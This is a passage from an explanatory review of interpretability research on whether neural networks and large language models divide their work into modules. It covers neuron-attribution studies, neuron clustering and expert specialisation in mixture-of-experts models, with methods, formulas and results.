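Generalising from the skulls to language models is much harder. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that drawing one picture is a toy problem, and they address several other objections:

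- The trained network might look orderly along directions that combine several neurons. They tried other directions, including random ones, and the trained skull still fell apart while the Picbreeder skull changed in meaningful ways.
- Picbreeder networks use unusual activation functions, such as sine waves, that make symmetry easy to express. Networks trained with ordinary ReLUs were also fractured.
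- Showing selected weights could exaggerate the contrast. They published the results for every weight.

Another difficulty is that the training data covered the entire picture. The network never had to predict a pixel it hadn't seen, so it could learn each side of the skull separately without performing worse. A language model constantly has to process new text, so it benefits more from learning general rules.

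Kumar and colleagues' evidence from language models is also weak. GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but three times answered 10 instead of 9 for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. They infer that it used different mechanisms for different objects, but it could also have used one unreliable mechanism that some words disrupted. They note that such failures become rarer in larger models, and argue that the fractures could remain even when the failures don't appear. That is possible, but then only experiments on the models' internals can show whether the fractures are there.

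### Separate neurons for different kinds of reasoning

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) reports such experiments on six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. The experiments used 46 tasks from four domains: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. Neuroscientists associate each domain with a different network in the human brain, although many of these tasks have never been tested on people.

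Each problem came with a slightly altered version that had a different answer, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. Han and colleagues scored each neuron by

score = (activation on the original − activation on the altered version) × gradient

where the gradient measures how much the neuron affects the model's preference for the right answer. They then compared the top 0.1 percent of neurons for each pair of tasks. The overlap averaged 12.9 percent within a domain and 3.0 percent between domains. An algorithm that grouped the tasks by overlap, without knowing the domains, largely recovered the four domains.

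To test whether the neurons mattered, they replaced the activations of one task's top neurons and measured the drop in accuracy on other tasks:

| Domain of the replaced neurons | Drop on other tasks in the domain | Drop on tasks in other domains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Language | 20.4 points | under 0.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
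| Social reasoning | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

The neurons for different domains were mostly in the same middle and late layers, so modules in this sense don't occupy separate regions of the network. The older and much weaker GPT-2 separated language from the rest but didn't separate the three kinds of reasoning. This suggests the finer division comes with the ability to do the tasks, and makes shared vocabulary a less likely explanation for it.

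This is much stronger evidence of specialisation than the earlier work on small networks provided, but it probably overstates how separate the domains are. A neuron that behaves identically on both versions of a problem scores zero, even if the model can't solve the problem without it. Neurons that process the question or find the relevant numbers could easily score zero, and several domains might share them. Even the measured overlap of 3.0 percent between domains is far above chance, since two random sets of that size would share only about 0.1 percent of their neurons.

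Han and colleagues' results also give a reason to reconsider reuse, because arithmetic problems in different formats, such as digits and words, relied on many of the same neurons. In the double-addition experiment, the two sums entered through different inputs with their own weights. A transformer applies the same weights at every position in a text, so two sums can reach the same neurons more easily. However, the shared neurons could also represent the answer after the network has calculated it differently for each format.

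Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, tried to find modules without choosing the domains beforehand. Their algorithm sorts a model's neurons and input texts into matching groups so that each group of neurons is highly active on its own texts. It produced better-balanced and more active groups than standard clustering methods on three Qwen2.5 models. But because it has to put every neuron in exactly one group, it would return modules for any network, so it is useful for exploring a model but unsuitable for testing whether the model is modular.

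### Experts in mixture-of-experts models

Many recent language models have divisions built in. In a *mixture-of-experts* model, each layer contains many small networks called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. The layer's output is

y = g₁E₁(x) + g₂E₂(x) + … + gₙEₙ(x)

where Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i and gᵢ is the weight the router gives it, which is zero for most experts. Engineers adopted this design mainly to save computation, so the experts need not correspond to jobs that a person would recognise.

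Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, found that the experts in mixture-of-experts models specialize in narrow tasks instead of broad subjects. An expert might close brackets in LaTeX, the typesetting system for scientific papers, without handling LaTeX in general. They also trained probes to detect 58 concepts from the activations of 1 to 64 neurons. In mixture-of-experts models, a single neuron was often nearly enough. Ordinary models typically needed more, and the difference was greatest for mixture-of-experts models whose routers chose the smallest share of experts.

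The comparison somewhat favours the experts. The researchers tested each expert only on tokens the router had already sent to it, which makes some concepts easier to pick out, but they did not filter tokens this way for a single ordinary layer. They also reported the best expert in the whole model.

In *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026), a language model sorted the 128 experts of one layer into eleven domains based on their labels. Computing had 28 experts, and mathematics and reasoning had 20. Another 36 belonged to three domains that aren't subjects, such as the form of the text. This supports Herbst and colleagues' view that a list of school subjects is the wrong set of categories, although sorting labels can't show whether the experts work independently.

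Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, looked at the neurons inside the experts of six models. They gave each neuron a score for each domain, such as mathematics, medicine or code:

importance = √(sum over tokens of (routing weight × activation)²) × length of the neuron's output vector

They then selected the top 6.25 percent of neurons in each layer. The sets selected using two separate samples of text from the same domain overlapped by 58 to 74 percent, compared with 15 to 24 percent for samples from different domains. Random sets would overlap by about 6 percent.

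About 13 to 23 percent of experts held more than their share of the neurons specific to a given domain, and together these experts contained 66 to 83 percent of those neurons. But they also held neurons for other domains, so the boundaries that engineers built into the model only partly match its division of labour. Zhou and colleagues think this explains why earlier researchers disagreed about whether experts specialise by subject.

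The division also kept changing during training. The ranking of neurons was still shifting after the importance of whole experts had settled, so an expert can look stable while its neurons reorganise considerably. The later training that turns the model into an assistant barely changed the ranking of neurons.

The neuron sets depended on a question's format as well as its subject. When Zhou and colleagues compared multiple-choice questions with text generation in the same subject or language, the neuron sets overlapped by an average of 35 percent, whereas those from two samples in the same format overlapped by 61 to 67 percent. Someone who used multiple-choice questions to find a model's "medicine neurons" would therefore miss many of the neurons that matter when the model writes about medicine.
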